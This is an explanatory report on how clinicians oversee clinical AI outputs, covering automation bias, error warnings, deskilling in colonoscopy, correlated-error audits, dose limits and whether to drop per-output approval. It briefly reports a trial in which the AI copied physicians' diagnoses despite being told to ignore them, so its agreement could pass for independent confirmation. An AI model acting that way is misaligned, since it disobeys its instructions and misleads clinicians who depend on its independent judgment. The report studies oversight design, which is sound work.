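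When the AI was wrong, participants with the card moved their eyes between its answer and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3. But they rejected only 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% without the card, and Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. In a yes-or-no task, someone who guessed would reject about half. The card's explanations therefore led people to check more but did not clearly help them reach the right answer.

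More persuasive explanations can backfire. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. A card that points to a part of the X-ray seems safer than a fluent argument because the clinician still has to judge the image, but it would be less useful for diagnoses that depend on many findings.

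### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes takes little effort and seems to make them more careful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with students and online volunteers, not clinicians. Participants judged whether images of tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on which of two colors was more common. The AI gave wrong advice on every sample of one type, which made up 10 of the 60 images. Participants then classified more samples without the AI.

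In the first experiment, with 175 students, the error rates on that type of sample were:

| What participants read about the AI | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

The second and third messages contain the same information, but only the one about errors led to results significantly different from those with no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors made with AI advice from about 30% to 17%.

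In the third experiment, however, participants who received the warning still made more errors than people who did the task without AI. The warning therefore removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

People can also know how often an AI errs and still follow its wrong recommendations, because knowing the error rate does not help them work out which recommendations are wrong. The students who received no accuracy figure estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they also made the most errors.

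In the first experiment, participants did just as well with the warning on samples where the AI was right. But anyone could check those answers by comparing two colors. When the evidence is harder to read, a warning will probably make clinicians reject more correct outputs as well as more incorrect ones. Its effect may also fade if they see it every day, as happens with drug alerts.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

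Clinicians who commit to their own answer first have something to compare the AI's answer with. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared both orders, with 27 physicians seeing the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 giving their own first.

Having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's output did not improve the results. Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85% and those who judged first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (3.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Judging first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference was not significant.

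This is weaker evidence against judging first than it seems. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI did well on these cases alone, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Judging first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and the trial did not test those cases separately. Among the physicians who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis, so its advice sometimes made their answers worse.

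The trial also found, unexpectedly, that the AI copied the physicians, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard their answers. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who had made a mistake might then have taken the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

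A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case before the physician enters an answer and hiding the result until then, so that neither influences the other's first answer. The physician would still have to do a full assessment, which takes up much of the time the AI is supposed to save. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

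### Forcing a pause

Software could also make clinicians wait or answer a question before they accept an output. The idea comes from "cognitive forcing", techniques meant to make people stop and reconsider a first impression. The evidence is thin and discouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. That trial did not involve AI advice, so it does not show whether a pause would help clinicians catch AI errors.

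A pause gives the clinician time but no new evidence. It might help a clinician who would notice the error on rereading the patient's message, but not one who lacks the knowledge to recognize it. The delay is easier to predict than the benefit. A ten-second pause on each of 300 outputs a day adds up to 50 minutes, and in an emergency each pause also uses up part of the intervention window.

### Reviewing only some cases

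If clinicians check fewer outputs, they can spend longer on each. For example, Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest. His proposal draws partly on a finding, reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, that AI advice helped most when the AI was confident and the clinician was not, while uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse.

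Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs with 40 errors, and that clinicians who check all of them quickly catch 40% of the errors, or 16. If 28 of the errors are among the 200 outputs in which the AI has the least confidence, clinicians could check only those, spend three times as long on each and still save 40% of their time. If the extra time raised their catch rate to 60%, they would catch about 17 errors. But nobody would check the other 12, which might be the most dangerous. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 outputs would contain about eight errors, and clinicians would catch about five.

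The best trial evidence comes from the MASAI breast screening trial, where using the AI's risk score to choose between one and two readers did not lead to more interval cancers. This supports dropping the second reader for low-risk mammograms, but not leaving them unread, because at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

Reviewers can use more than the AI's own confidence to select cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest also reviewing outputs with unsupported citations, outputs that change when the model runs again on the same patient, and cases that are rare, atypical or urgent. They have not compared this approach with reviewing a random sample.

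### Why a second check can fail

Many remedies amount to adding another check, such as a second clinician or a second AI system. Another check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of errors:

- If they miss errors independently, both miss 20% × 20% = 4%.
- If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing.

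Real checks usually fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 separately developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

They propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a language model's before adopting the model. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without AI, the model assesses the same cases, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician is wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), about half the 1.5% in the example.

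A clinician's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well they can correct an AI. The clinicians described above are right in 90.5% of all cases, but in only 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong. If they see the model's answer before deciding, automation bias may reduce that 80% further.

The audit would be hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than, for example, 1.2 times what independence predicts, and treating the result as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that limit. They calculate that a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases. A smaller audit could still reveal a very large overlap, which is probably its most realistic use.

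The framework gives a reason to prefer a person over a second AI system as the checker. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. This advantage shrinks if the physician defers to the model or the model copies the physician, as it did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. It can also shrink after an update if the new version makes fewer errors overall but more in the cases that clinicians find hard. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit after every major update.

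### Losing the skill to override

A clinician who relies on AI for years may lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. This would matter most for omissions, because finding a cancer the AI missed takes the same skill as finding it without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether AI was used. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier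 colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Lost skill may not have caused the drop. The study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, and it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have influenced the result. Workload may be one. The study included 1,382 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, with and without AI, compared with 795 before, even though it left out the first 100 at each center.

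Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). According to The Hospitalist, the drop was larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers saw this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but it could also be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average.

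It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Endoscopists may also have looked less carefully on days when the AI was off, without losing any skill. In their reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating. They add that if the effect is real, it could make AI look better than it is in randomized trials, because doctors who also use AI would do worse without it in the comparison group.

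A later study found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
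|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. The confidence intervals exclude a drop as large as the Polish one, but the Polish study counted patients with adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure leaves out small ones. The Polish endoscopists may mainly have missed small adenomas. AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian endoscopists while it was on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

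Some critics think "deskilling" is the wrong word. The letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the study it discusses, argues that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

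Airlines have long faced the same problem with automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, describes how airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions are good, and how the European Union requires 48 hours in simulators every three years. They suggest similar minimums for clinicians, unannounced breaks from AI, and simulations in which the AI fails. They also propose that trainees learn basic skills before they get access to AI, since someone who has always used it may never acquire those skills.

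If the AI works, patients lose its benefit when clinicians practice without it. If the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would miss polyps in about eight more patients per 1,000 colonoscopies, based on the detection rates with AI and before AI. Radiologists can avoid this loss by reading a scan unaided and then looking at the AI's marks. They get the practice and the patient still gets the benefit of the AI, though the reading takes longer.

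### Controls that need no vigilance

Some controls prevent harm even if nobody notices the error. The simplest is a hard dose limit. If software blocks any insulin dose above 20 units, a nurse can't give 40 units to a patient who needs 4, even if an AI system recommends it and the nurse is too tired to notice the mistake. In the prescription review study described earlier, mandatory alerts were far more effective than simple reminders.

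The limit doesn't stop errors below it, so a recommendation of 15 units would get through and could still be dangerous for this patient. Lowering the limit would stop more errors but also delay treatment for patients who need large doses. Limits based on the patient's weight and usual dose would reduce this problem, but they would fail if the record contained the wrong weight. A dose limit also can't correct an omission. The hospital would need a different rule for that, such as paging a nurse if the software has not produced a recommendation by a set time, and the nurse would still have to respond.

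Hospitals can also restrict where they use the AI. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use when the crosswind exceeds a certified limit. Utah's prescription pilot similarly restricts which drugs the AI can renew. This kind of restriction is most reliable when ordinary software enforces it by checking each prescription against a list, because a language model may not follow instructions to stay within the restriction. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can make generative AI stay within clear limits.

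Restrictions reduce the benefits of AI along with the risks. If a hospital bars a tool from reading children's scans because there is too little evidence of how it performs on them, children are safe from its errors but also lose any help it could have given.

### Should hospitals stop requiring approval?

With controls like these in place, a hospital might stop asking clinicians to approve every output. The main argument is that clinicians could prevent more harm by spending that time on other work. At one minute each, approving 10,000 prescription renewals takes 167 hours. If clinicians catch 20 harmful errors in that time, they spend more than eight hours per error caught. Approval also delays correct outputs and leads to false overrides, and in some experiments the AI alone did better than clinicians who used it.

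Repeated mistakes are the easiest kind to find by checking a sample. This helps answer the objection that software can repeat a mistake very quickly. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that a biased AI system could make its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Suppose that a fault makes 1% of 10,000 daily prescription renewals wrong, and that reviewers check a random 10% afterwards. The sample will contain about ten of the 100 wrong renewals. If reviewers have a 50% chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all ten is about 0.1%. They would probably discover the fault on the first day, though perhaps after some of the 100 patients had taken the wrong drug. The sample would not reveal a fault that every reviewer tends to overlook, but approving each renewal would not have stopped it either.

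Sampling works much less well for rare mistakes that each have a different cause. For those, having a clinician approve each output may be the only chance to protect the patient, and this matters most when the harm is severe and irreversible. Ong and colleagues argue that clinical judgment should remain the last safeguard. They also cite a large international survey in which patients preferred clinicians to lead the diagnosis when AI was involved. This preference is a good reason to keep a clinician responsible for patients' care, but it doesn't establish whether that clinician should approve every output.

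Removing approval could also be hard to reverse. Clinicians who no longer check renewals may lose the habit and the skill, and the hospital may have reassigned the time they spent checking before it discovers a problem. It therefore seems sensible to remove approval first for decisions with a long intervention window, such as renewals of a blood pressure drug, and to keep it for decisions like a chemotherapy dose, where a single mistake can be fatal.
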